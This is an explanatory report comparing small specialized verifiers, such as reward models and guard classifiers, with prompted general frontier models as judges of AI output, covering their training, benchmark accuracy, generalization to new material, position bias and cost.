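# Small Specialized Verifiers and General Frontier Models as Judges of AI Output

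## What are the two kinds of checker, and how does each reach a verdict?

Developers increasingly use AI systems to judge the output of other AI systems. A checker is any model or program that does this judging, and the policy is the model whose output it judges. Human raters apply subtler criteria, but human rating does not scale. Older automatic measures count the words an answer shares with a reference text, which works poorly when a good answer can take many forms. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) recount in *JEV-as-a-Judge* that language models took over much of the judging for these reasons.

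A specialized verifier is a model trained mainly to judge. It is usually small, with anywhere from under 1 billion to a few tens of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). A general judge is a general-purpose model that follows judging instructions in a prompt and has had no training specifically for judging. It is often a frontier model, one of the most capable available. The choice between them affects the cost and quality of AI development. It also matters for scalable oversight, the effort to supervise systems whose work the supervisor could not do or fully check unaided. Many scalable oversight schemes rely on a weaker but specialized checker.

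### One wrong answer and its verdicts

Tim cancels a cable package that costs 60 dollars a month. He replaces it with Netflix for 10 dollars and a bundle of Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost 10 dollars each, at 20% off. How much does he save? A language model answered 42 dollars. Its solution missed the word "each" and applied the discount to 10 dollars instead of 20, so it priced the bundle at 8 dollars and Tim's new total at 18. The bundle costs 16 dollars, so Tim pays 26 and saves 34.

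In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) gave this solution to two specialized verifiers they had trained on grade-school maths. One returned a single number, 0.999, indicating near certainty that the solution is correct. The other checked each step in writing, marked the price of the bundle as incorrect, worked out the 16 dollars and ended with "No". Its score was 0.0015. A general judge would also return text, in whatever form its prompt specifies.

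The example favors the verifier that writes. On a harder problem, about the equation of a line, that verifier gave a wrong solution a score of 0.438, which is correctly below one half, but not by much. The other verifier gave the same solution 0.827.

### Scalar reward models

A reward model is a specialized verifier whose judgment is used as a training signal or to pick the best of several answers. A scalar reward model outputs one number for an answer and no text. To build one, developers usually start from an ordinary language model, whose last layer assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). They replace that layer with a small one that turns the model's internal state at the end of the answer into a score.

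The training data are preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two answers, with the better answer labeled "chosen" and the worse one "rejected". The labels come from people, automatic tests or other language models, as Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) describe in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models.

A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, connects scores to labels. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength and that observed preferences are a noisy reflection of those strengths. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that answer $y_1$ beats answer $y_2$ is then

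$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r(x,y_1)}$ gives the second form. Training looks for the scores that make the observed labels most probable, which means minimizing, on average over all pairs, the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

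Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the full derivation.

Suppose the model scores the chosen answer −14.5 and the rejected answer −16.0. The difference is 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5) = 1/(1 + 0.223) \approx 0.82$, so the model gives the chosen answer an 82% probability of being the better one. The loss for this pair is $-\log 0.82$, about 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 18% and the loss about 1.70. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of one minus the probability, which is 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin hardly change it.

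The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so adding 100 to every score for one prompt alone would not change the loss. Training therefore does not fix a zero point for any given prompt. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a score of −14.5, which is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt. A poem that scores −14.5 may be better than a maths solution that scores +3.

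Some scalar models, including the verifier that returned 0.999 for Tim's bill, learn from single answers. Zhang and colleagues trained this verifier on individual solutions labeled correct or incorrect, so its output lies between 0 and 1 and estimates the chance that a solution is right. In principle, such scores can mean the same thing from one problem to the next. Researchers call a model that learns from the final result in this way an outcome reward model.

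### Process reward models

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. In the version Lambert describes, the training labels are +1 for a correct step, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for an incorrect one. Given Tim's bill, a good process reward model would give a high score to the line about Netflix and a low score to the line that prices the bundle at 8 dollars. A user who needs one number for the whole solution can take the average of the step scores, or the lowest score, on the reasoning that one bad step invalidates the rest.

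Step labels take a lot of labor or computing to produce, and they do not always mean the same thing. Some come from annotators who decide whether a step is correct. Others come from sampling, in which a model finishes the solution many times from that step and the label is the share of attempts that end in the right answer. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey, separates these two meanings because a correct step may still not help reach the right answer. It also cites a case in which producing the labeled steps took about 2,457 GPU-hours and training the model on them took about 120.

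### Generative reward models

A generative reward model gives its verdict as text. In the simplest design by Zhang and colleagues, the input ends with the question whether the answer is correct, yes or no, and the score is the probability that the model assigns to the token "Yes". The design that caught the error in Tim's bill adds written reasoning before that token. Because the reasoning can itself go wrong, Zhang and colleagues usually sample it 32 times and average:

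$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p\big(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v_i\big), \qquad K = 32,$$

where $v_i$ is the $i$-th written check.

The verifier learns from examples of such checks. Zhang and colleagues gave a general model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, a correct solution, had it write the checks, and kept only those that reached the right verdict. They then trained the verifier without the correct solution, because it would not have one in use. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, instead used reinforcement learning, which rewards the judge for each correct verdict and gives it no example reasoning to imitate.

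Decision models are a recent type of checker that falls between the scalar and generative designs. A decision model such as Jev, from the company TypeSafe, takes a text and a question with fixed possible answers, and returns a probability for each answer in one pass without generating any text. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested fourteen decision models as judges. These models are borderline specialized, since they can answer questions about any text and judging AI output is only one use.

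### The prompted general judge

A general judge gets its grading criteria from a prompt, whereas a specialized verifier learns them from training data. Lambert reprints a widely used prompt from MT-Bench, a test of chat models. Its instructions are to compare two answers impartially on points such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, ignoring the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. The model must give a short explanation and then pick A or B as the better answer, or C for a tie.

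Other prompts have the judge score one answer, say from 1 to 10, or pick the best of several. Malik and colleagues tested generative models on sets of four answers, having them choose the best in one format and rate each answer separately in the other, and published the better result for each model. Comparing answers side by side can introduce position bias, a tendency to favor an answer because of its position. Wang and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter generative reward model picked the better answer 77.1% of the time when that answer came first and 65.1% when it came second. Careful studies therefore present every pair in both orders.

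### With and without a reference answer

Some checkers have a reference answer, meaning a known correct answer to compare against, and others don't. A checker told that Tim saves 34 dollars can reject an answer of 42 without doing any arithmetic. Without the reference answer, it has to solve the problem itself or find the faulty step. Li and colleagues make much the same distinction between verdicts that a judge can reach just by reading the text and verdicts that it must derive.

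Even comparing an answer with a reference takes some understanding. A simple matching program may reject "180 minutes" when the reference answer is "3 hours", an example from Wang and colleagues. Language models handle such equivalents better, which is one reason to use them where answers have no standard form. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) uses generative checkers with reference answers for reinforcement learning in domains beyond the usual maths, code and logic puzzles.

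Subramanian had a large general model, GPT-5.6, write a short reference answer for each prompt, then asked each decision model whether a response agreed with it. Most of the decision models became far more accurate, but GPT-5.6 was now solving the problems, so the result reflects both models together. Accuracy with a reference and accuracy without one measure different skills, so readers of a benchmark table need to know which one it reports.

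### What checkers are for

One of the three main uses of checkers is as a training signal. The policy produces answers, the checker scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. In the experiments of Raychev and colleagues, the policy writes two stories for the same prompt, the judge picks one, and the update shifts the policy toward it. After a few hundred rounds, the judge is comparing stories shaped by its earlier verdicts.

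A verifier can also choose the best of N answers. The policy stays unchanged and produces N candidates, and the user keeps the one with the highest score. Zhang and colleagues used a verifier built on a 9-billion-parameter model to select among Gemini 1.0 Pro's attempts at grade-school maths problems, which raised the share solved from 73% to 93.4%.

Checkers also screen the outputs of systems in use, and block or flag those that break a rule. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters that classify text as safe, controversial or unsafe. One version classifies an answer while it is still being generated, whereas earlier openly available guard models had to wait for the complete response.

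Best-of-N selection only ranks answers to one prompt, so a Bradley–Terry score is enough. Screening applies one threshold to every conversation, so it needs scores that are comparable across prompts, which Bradley–Terry training does nothing to ensure.

### Size and specialization are separate

"Small specialized verifier" and "large general judge" each join two properties that need not go together. All four combinations exist:

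| | Trained mainly to judge | General-purpose, with a judging prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Small** | Qwen3Guard, 0.6 to 8 billion parameters | Qwen3.5-4B, 4 billion parameters |
| **Large** | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, 117 billion parameters | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra |

Subramanian used Qwen3.5-4B and Opus 5.5 as judges, and Li and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra. The large specialized model is gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, a safety checker described on OpenAI's model page. Only 5.1 billion of its parameters are active at a time, so its "size" could mean either its total or its active parameter count.

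A fair test of specialization compares models of the same size. Raychev and colleagues come close to this with a 4-billion-parameter model. Their reference judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes. The small model agreed with it on 60.0% of story pairs before any training to judge and on 83.2% after reinforcement learning. Most of this gain depended on the kind of training, since the same model reached only 64.7% when it learned by imitating a larger model's written reasoning. To test the effect of size, the group trained judges from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

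A checker's accuracy can also depend on whether it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Subramanian compared Kev-4B, a small decision model, with the general Qwen3.5-4B. When the general model had to answer immediately, the two were statistically indistinguishable on four of five benchmarks. When it could use up to 4,000 tokens for reasoning, it scored 15.7 percentage points higher than Kev-4B on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs that tests objective correctness. It also took a median of 117 seconds per judgment, compared with 0.70 seconds for Kev-4B.

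Many published comparisons vary model size, output format, training data and whether the model was trained to judge, all at once. The baselines in *RightDiff* (2026) are typical. They compare prompted GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with four scalar reward models, three of which have 7 or 8 billion parameters. A gap between the two groups could come from any of these differences. One cannot simply subtract the effect of size, because it depends on the output format. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), scalar models lead at 7 to 8 billion parameters but gain little by 70 billion, while generative models improve a lot between 7 and 32 billion. Wang and colleagues controlled for the data better by training a Bradley–Terry baseline on the same prompts and responses as their own models. Raychev and colleagues acknowledge that their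 judges with and without reasoning also differ in training method.

### Why anyone would want either

The first argument for a small checker is that it is cheaper and faster. Li and colleagues paid 4.4 cents per 1,000 judgments for Jev, with a median wait of 0.15 seconds, and $12.18 for GPT-6 Astra, with a median wait of 1.89 seconds. In training, a checker may score every answer the policy produces, so such differences determine which checkers a team can use. *DecomposeRL* (2026), on checking factual claims, reports a run in which eight 400-million-parameter models replaced a 32-billion-parameter judge. Computing time fell from 240 GPU-hours to 48, plus a one-time 24 to train the small judges, and average accuracy fell from 86.3% to 85.8%.

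Some of the saving comes from small size, but much of it comes from giving a score without writing any text. Wang and colleagues' scalar model has 70 billion parameters and takes less than a tenth of a second per task, while their generative model has 32 billion and takes more than ten seconds.

A small checker is also easier to inspect and repair. A team that holds the weights can keep a version fixed, run it on thousands of known failures and retrain it. In *Our Own Jev* (2026), retraining a 4-billion-parameter judge took 41.6 minutes on one GPU. Customers of a hosted frontier model can rewrite the prompt, but they usually cannot change the model.

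A large general judge may have the knowledge of chemistry or case law needed to assess an answer, and it can take on a new task as soon as someone describes it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that a conventional safety classifier infers the rules from labeled examples, so changing the rules requires new examples and retraining. A reasoning model such as gpt-oss-safeguard can read the new rules directly. However, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, according to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*. OpenAI itself uses small, fast classifiers to decide which content its larger internal reasoning model should examine.

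## Which judges ordinary answers more accurately, and does the result hold on new material?

RewardBench 2, a benchmark by Malik and colleagues, tests specialized verifiers and general judges on the same 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real chatbot users. In five of the domains, the model must pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%.

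The answer key comes from a different procedure in each domain. For factuality (475 prompts), two language models independently judged the accuracy of every answer, and Malik and colleagues kept only the answers on which both agreed. For precise instruction following (160), a program tests whether the answer obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u". For maths (183), a majority vote among answers proposed the key, and the researchers then checked every item by hand. For safety (450), GPT-4o applied written rubrics, and the researchers again checked every item by hand. The right answer in the safety domain declines a request, and the three wrong ones comply.

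In the focus domain (495 prompts), the wrong answers respond to a slightly different question. One prompt asks for reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and the wrong answers cover its effects on diplomacy, the environment and public opinion. The last domain, ties (102), has prompts with many right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A checker does well there if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and gives the right ones similar scores.

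The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. An 8-billion-parameter scalar reward model has the highest overall score in the table by Malik and colleagues. It is one of eight reward models that Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) present in *Skywork-Reward-V2*.

| | Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall** | 84.1 | 79.5 | 76.5 |
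| Factuality | 84.6 | 75.5 | 82.7 |
| Precise instruction following | 66.3 | 61.9 | 41.9 |
| Maths | 77.6 | 89.8 | 74.9 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| Focus | 98.4 | 80.5 | 86.2 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 81.1 | 83.7 |

Most of the lead over Gemini comes from the focus domain, where the gap is 17.9 points. Without focus, the average lead would shrink from 4.6 points to 2.0. A checker can pass a focus item by noticing that an answer is off topic, but in maths it has to check the work, and Gemini leads there by 12.2 points.

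Training to judge seems to have mattered more than size, whether small or large. The Skywork model's small size was not what helped it, since the next two places went to specialized models with 72 and 70 billion parameters. Within the Skywork family, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scores only 61.3, and the 4-billion-parameter one scores 75.5, just below Claude Opus 4.

### Does the order still hold in 2026?

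The general judges in the table date from 2025. Nobody seems to have published RewardBench 2 scores for the frontier models of 2026, and there are good reasons to doubt that the ranking would be the same with them.

General models have become much better judges from one generation to the next. On JudgeBench, Liu and colleagues list GPT-4o at 59.8% and o3-mini, a later OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, at 86.2% on its highest reasoning setting. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scores lower than o3-mini overall, at 80.0%. It loses on reasoning (75.5% to 89.8%) and coding (78.6% to 100%), but wins on knowledge questions (76.6% to 67.5%) and narrowly on maths (89.3% to 87.5%). Gemini's advantage in maths on RewardBench 2 therefore does not extend to every general model.

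Newer general models also score higher on benchmarks in other areas. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* tests judges on images and on mixtures of images and text, with 1,000 expert-labeled pairs for each of four tasks. GPT-4o reached 59%, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 66 to 75%, and Gemini 3 Pro 75 to 80%, while humans exceed 90%. On recordings of AI agents using computers, *OSReward* (2026) ranks Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 above GPT-5, and GPT-4o well below all three.

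A 4.6-point lead is small next to such gains. Specialized verifiers have also improved. An experimental version of the Skywork model, trained on more data, scores 86.5 on RewardBench 2. The table is a snapshot of mid-2025, but it does show that an 8-billion-parameter model could beat much larger general models of its own generation.

### How curated data can beat size

Liu and colleagues trained the Skywork models with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss and no special architecture. They changed the data instead, collecting 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets, and selecting 26 million of them in two stages.

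In the first stage, human annotators label a "gold" set under a strict protocol. They must use a search engine when judging a pair depends on facts, and have a language model run the code when it depends on code. They may consult frontier models, but they make the final judgment themselves. Several strong language models then label a "silver" set, with similar gold examples in their prompts. The team trains a reward model on the silver labels and tests it on the gold ones.

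The test results determine which pairs get labels next. Let $p$ be the probability that the reward model gives to the answer people preferred. For each gold pair, the pipeline retrieves $k$ similar unlabeled pairs, where

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5. \end{cases}$$

Each gold pair that the model gets wrong adds eight similar pairs. A pair it gets right adds three if $p = 0.7$ and one if $p = 0.95$. New labels therefore go mostly to the kinds of pairs the model gets wrong or is less sure about. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs.

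The second stage uses no human annotators. The reward model from the first stage checks tens of millions of further pairs and keeps those whose existing labels match its predictions. Language models judge the remaining pairs. A second reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, provides another filter.

Curating the pairs made a large difference in experiments with an early version of the dataset. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the team's small initial dataset did not improve results, but 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the early version, were enough to train an 8-billion-parameter model that outperformed the best earlier open reward model, which has 70 billion parameters.

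The source of the labels mattered too. In a single-round test, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. In a separate comparison, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers added 0.4 points, while those who used the full protocol and its tools added 3.2.

The Bradley–Terry loss helps explain why wrong labels do so much harm. When a model correctly gives the better answer a 95% chance of being preferred, a correct label produces a gradient of size 0.05 on the score difference, while a reversed label produces one of size 0.95 in the opposite direction. One reversed label therefore offsets about nineteen correct ones on similar pairs.

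The protocol result also weakens the claim that a small model beat large ones unaided. The small model learned from labels made by people using search engines and frontier assistants, and from silver labels written by large models. Training on many of these judgments, which took considerable effort or compute to make, produces a model that needs little compute to run. This works best when new answers resemble those in the training data.

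Larger models still do better when the training data stay the same. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on one preference mixture, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 72.8 on RewardBench 2 while the 70-billion-parameter version scored 76.1. The starting model's skills also carry over to the reward model. In maths, a reward model built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 scored 71.6, slightly above the 70-billion-parameter Llama's 69.9.

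### Are reward models tuned to the benchmarks?

A developer who checks a reward model against a public benchmark while building it can end up with a model that does well on that benchmark and little else. This seems to have happened with the first RewardBench, from 2024. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that those scoring above 90 on it did not do consistently better on newer benchmarks than those scoring about 80. Of the top 20 models, 16 shared a starting model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. Malik and colleagues found that leading models scored at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2. Scores on the two versions also agreed less for other developers' models than for those Malik's group had trained, which may be a sign that the other developers' models were tuned to the first version.

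The objection is weaker for the Skywork model's score on RewardBench 2, because most of that benchmark's prompts were new and it had not been released when Liu and colleagues ran their main data experiments. The older benchmarks were available throughout, and the team used the average score across them to compare ways of curating data.

A separate test has since reproduced Skywork-Reward-V2's strong results. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026) compared an 8-billion-parameter version with two general judges from the Qwen3 family, following an analysis plan fixed before any test items were scored. On RewardBench 2 without the ties domain, the Skywork model scored 87.6%, against 67.5% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 73.2% for the 32-billion-parameter one. On JudgeBench, the scores were 76.4%, 61.1% and 61.5%, respectively. However, the general judges were limited to 64 tokens per reply,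 too few to work through a hard problem. The test also reused public benchmarks, so it cannot rule out tuning to those benchmarks.

The results were very different on new material. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) rewrote prompts from six benchmarks into more complex versions and collected answers from 20 language models. They tested ten reward models, and for each pair they picked the ten cases on which the two disagreed most strongly. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged which answer was better. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that leads RewardBench 2 came last, agreeing with Claude in 24.9% of its cases. An older 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, which scores 75.8 on RewardBench 2, came first with 91.6%.

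The 24.9% can't be read as an ordinary accuracy rate, because in nearly every selected case one of the two reward models agrees with Claude and the other does not. The ten rates therefore average about 50% however good the models are. The test leaves out the many pairs on which reward models agree. It also treats the verdicts of Claude, a general judge, as correct, and no human checked the ranking. Even so, these features alone can't easily explain a fall from first to last, which suggests that the new Skywork model makes some large errors on unusual answers that RewardBench 2 does not contain.

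### Narrow training and unfamiliar tasks

Small models do best when the task is narrow. In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) trained separate models to judge chat, reasoning and safety, in sizes of 150 and 400 million parameters. Together, the three 400-million-parameter models averaged 86.4% on the first RewardBench, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They scored higher than Claude in reasoning (91.2% to 84.7%) and safety (89.3% to 81.6%), but much lower in chat (78.8% to 93.0%).

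A single 400-million-parameter model trained on all three domains averaged 75.6%, less than the 78.4% of three 150-million-parameter specialists. Averaging the specialists' weights into one general model did not work either. Pan's models receive both answers at once, whereas the official test scores each answer separately, so the comparison with Claude is approximate.

Early specialized judges did poorly outside the task they had trained for. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested four judges with 7 to 13 billion parameters and found that they came close to GPT-4 or beat it on their own test sets. One of them, Prometheus, had learned to grade single answers. When it had to pick the better of two answers on another judge's test set, it was right 24.6% of the time. This rose to 54.2% when it graded each answer separately and the grades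 were compared. On conversations with several turns, the four judges scored between 48.7% and 55.2%, compared with 66.9% for GPT-4.

The specialized judges were weakest on pairs in which the wrong answer was more polished. Their accuracy on four such test sets ranged from 16.5% to 46.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing, while GPT-4 scored between 64% and 77%. Huang and colleagues also rewrote the prompt for two of the judges to focus on one quality, such as factual accuracy, but the verdicts hardly changed. They concluded that training had turned the judges into single-task classifiers that could no longer follow new instructions.

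These results are partly out of date. The four judges used early open models, and much of their training data came from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scores 98.4% on RewardBench 2's focus domain, which borrows its method from LLMBar, the benchmark behind those polished wrong answers. Better data can evidently teach a judge to reject such answers. The inability to follow new instructions is a different problem, because a scalar reward model can receive grading instructions only inside the prompt it is scoring.

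### Newer models and unseen questions

Developers train a specialized verifier on answers from the models available at the time. As models improve, their answers change, and their mistakes may become harder to spot. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how these changes affect a judge.

They sorted nine language models into a weak group and a strong group by how often each solved olympiad-style maths problems. The weak, mostly older models solved 17 to 26% of them in a single attempt, and the strong ones 42 to 50%. They paired a correct and an incorrect answer from each model's solutions, then trained judges with 8 and 24 billion parameters on pairs from one group or the other, using three common training methods. A judge got credit for a pair only if it picked the correct answer both when that answer was shown first and when it was shown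 second.

Write $\text{Acc}_{e}(J_{t})$ for the accuracy of a judge trained on group $t$ and tested on group $e$. The first measure is the change when a judge trained on weak models' answers meets strong models' answers:

$$\text{FutureProof} = \text{Acc}_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{weak}}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{weak}}).$$

On the maths problems, this measure was negative for every judge and every training method. The judge may be out of date, or strong models' wrong answers may be harder to recognize. A second measure helps separate these causes by comparing this judge with one trained on strong models' answers, with both tested on those answers. Retraining consistently helped, so part of the decline came from outdated training data.

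Judges transferred much more easily in the reverse direction. Those trained on strong models' answers lost little accuracy on weak models' answers, and sometimes did better than judges trained on weak models' answers. Training first on the older answers and then on the newer ones gave the most even performance across both.

Singh and colleagues also tested the trained judges on new answers to questions from their training set and on new answers to unseen questions. All the judges were less accurate on the unseen questions, so some of their apparent skill was knowledge of particular problems. These tests compare trained judges only with each other, so they do not show whether a general judge would have lost less accuracy.

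*JudgePanel* (2026), by Qian, Zhang and colleagues, offers a partial remedy. They start from records of several language models discussing which of two answers is better. In one record, the question is how long 20 shirts take to dry in the sun if 5 shirts take 4 hours. Both answers multiply the time by four and get 16 hours. One model writes that shirts dry side by side, so the time is still 4 hours, and the panel's final verdict is a tie. Qian and colleagues kept about 8,700 records in which the panel's verdict matched the human label and trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write the whole discussion itself. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, using rewards for the verdict and for the quality of the discussion.

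The resulting judge scored 74.5% on JudgeBench. The best of its twelve rivals, a general reasoning model with 70 billion parameters, scored 67.1%. Specialized judges of that size did no better. One scored 65.8% on JudgeBench despite reaching 90.5% on the first RewardBench. Further training on 200 to 500 labeled examples from related but separate datasets raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's score to 77.9% on JudgeBench and added 1 to 2.5 points on three other benchmarks. A few hundred correctly labeled examples can therefore be enough to update a specialized verifier for new material. All twelve rivals were open models with 70 billion parameters or fewer, so these results don't show how the judge compares with a frontier model.

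### Tastes that differ from user to user

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether a checker can adapt to what a particular user wants, whereas the benchmarks so far rank one answer as better for everyone. Each of its 1,097 items has four answers in different styles and four prompts, each best suited to a different answer. In an item about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition, and another asks for an explanation for a teenagers' safety workshop. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, which test whether wording alone changes the checker's ranking.

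An 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model and a general Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters were about equally accurate. The small model chose correctly in 69.97% of pairs and the large one in 69.77%. When picking the best of four answers, the small model was right 49.16% of the time and the large one 49.27%. The small model was more consistent, giving the same complete ranking for all three wordings in 57.95% of cases, compared with 16.34% for the large one.

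Part of this difference comes from how the large model had to respond. It wrote out a ranking of all four answers, which has 24 possible orders, and any change in the order counts as inconsistent. When it rated each answer separately, its consistency rose to 40.01%, but its pairwise accuracy fell to 58.08%. Neither method matched the small model on both measures.

The way a model is used to judge answers can affect accuracy more than its size. Qwen 2.5, a general model with 7 billion parameters, reached 43.8% pairwise accuracy when it rated answers separately, 58.2% when it ranked them, and 66.8% when a verifier method scored them. Separate ratings probably scored below 50% because ties count as errors. Moving from 7 to 235 billion parameters raised ranking accuracy by 11.5 points, about half the 23-point difference between the best and worst methods at 7 billion parameters.

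The choice of small model mattered too. The Skywork model built on Qwen3 did best here. The one built on Llama 3.1 came second with 67.99%, although it leads RewardBench 2 with 84.1 to the Qwen3 model's 78.4. Zhou and Li had language models write all the tailored prompts and answers, so real users' preferences might produce another ranking. But an accuracy of about 49% in choosing among four answers suggests that neither type of checker adapts well to individual preferences.

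### Position bias and written reasoning

A scalar reward model scores each answer separately, so the order of the answers can hardly affect its choice. General judges usually see the answers side by side. In Nandakishore's test, swapping the order changed the Skywork model's choice in 0.2% of cases and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge's choice in 21.9%.

Ordinary accuracy figures can conceal this fault. In the tests by Qian and colleagues, the general Llama 3.3 model with 70 billion parameters scored 63.1% on JudgeBench, but it chose correctly in both orders for only 46.9% of pairs. In about 31% of pairs, its choice of the better answer changed when the order was swapped. A judge that picks the same position both times is right in one order and wrong in the other, so these pairs contribute around 15.6 points to the score. Adding those points to 46.9 gives 62.5, close to the reported accuracy.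 About a quarter of that accuracy therefore came from pairs the model did not judge consistently.

Specialized judges that read both answers at once have the same problem to a lesser degree. The 14-billion-parameter judge from *JudgePanel* was consistent across both orders on 82.6% of JudgeBench pairs and correct in both orders on 68.0%. Its lead over the Llama model grows from 11 points to 21 when a pair counts only if the judge is correct in both orders.

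Small general judges are more accurate and show less position bias when they write out their reasoning first. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the first RewardBench, with and without a reasoning phase. Reasoning raised the largest model's average accuracy from 79.1% to 89.7%, using 1.8 times the compute. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt improved accuracy less than half as much and used 8.2 times the compute. When the order of the answers was swapped, the judge kept its choice in 91.3% of cases with reasoning and 83.4% without.

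The benefit of reasoning varied greatly by task. For the 4-billion-parameter model, reasoning added 19 points on maths and coding, 19 on difficult chat questions, and only 1 on easy chat questions. On safety, a written rubric worked better than reasoning (95.3% against 87.7%). The smallest model stayed below 50% on safety and on difficult chat questions even with reasoning. Jayarao and colleagues take this as evidence that a judge needs some minimum capability before reasoning can help.

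### A reward model that matches the policy

The most accurate specialized verifier is not always the best choice for training. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same policy, the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3, by reinforcement learning. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models built from the policy's own lineage raised that average to around 60, and it made little difference whether they scored 49.8 or 68.5 on RewardBench 2. Reward models from a different lineage often helped much less, even with higher benchmark scores.

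Even a small mismatch can hurt results. One of the unsuitable starting points was Llama 3.1 Instruct, which shares a base model with Tulu 3 and differs only in its later training. Results also suffered when the reward model had learned from one collection of prompts and the policy trained on another. Static accuracy predicted results much better when the policy stayed fixed. Across 113 reward models, scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with results from picking the best of 16 answers.

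Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a successful reward model and apply it to their own policy's lineage. This fits the shelf-life results, which also support regular retraining over keeping one permanent checker. However, it could reduce the advantage of being small, because a reward model that starts from the policy itself is as large as the policy. None of the 17 reward models was smaller than the policy it trained, so we don't yet know whether a smaller model from a frontier policy's lineage would work as well. The experiment did not include general judges, so it does not show whether they also need to share the policy's lineage.

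## Can a small checker keep up when the work is hard?

Whether a small checker can keep up depends largely on whether it has a reference answer. One physics problem asks for the path of a particle that starts from rest at x = 10 and accelerates at a constant rate in both the x and y directions. The reference answer is $y = \frac{2}{3}x - \frac{20}{3}$. A language model worked out the motion and gave $x = \frac{3}{2}y + 10$. A checker with the reference answer can ignore the mechanics, but it still has to find the final equation in a long solution and recognize that both equations describe the same line.

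### Comparing with a known answer

The particle problem comes from *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), a set of 3,989 university-level and competition questions in maths, physics, chemistry and biology. The reasoning model QwQ-32B answered each question in about 4,500 tokens on average, and human experts marked the answers as correct or incorrect. Each checker then received the question, QwQ-32B's answer and the reference answer.

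The smallest xVerify model, a specialized verifier with 0.5 billion parameters, was right 88.6% of the time. It outscored eight of the nine general models tested, which had 7 to 32 billion parameters. The ninth, Qwen3-14B, scored 91.1%, slightly above the best specialized verifier (90.9%). Neither training to judge nor size guarantees a good result. Another small verifier, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 81.9% and beat only three of the nine general models, while Qwen3-32B scored 84.7%, well below the smaller Qwen3-14B.

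Specialization helped most where a correct answer can take many forms. In biology, where a Latin name and a common name can both be right, the xVerify models scored 87 to 90%, while the three general Qwen2.5 models scored 55 to 62%. In physics, however, the general model Qwen3-14B beat every specialized verifier. Limiting output to eight tokens did not reduce the xVerify models' accuracy, but the general reasoning models gave no valid verdicts at that limit.

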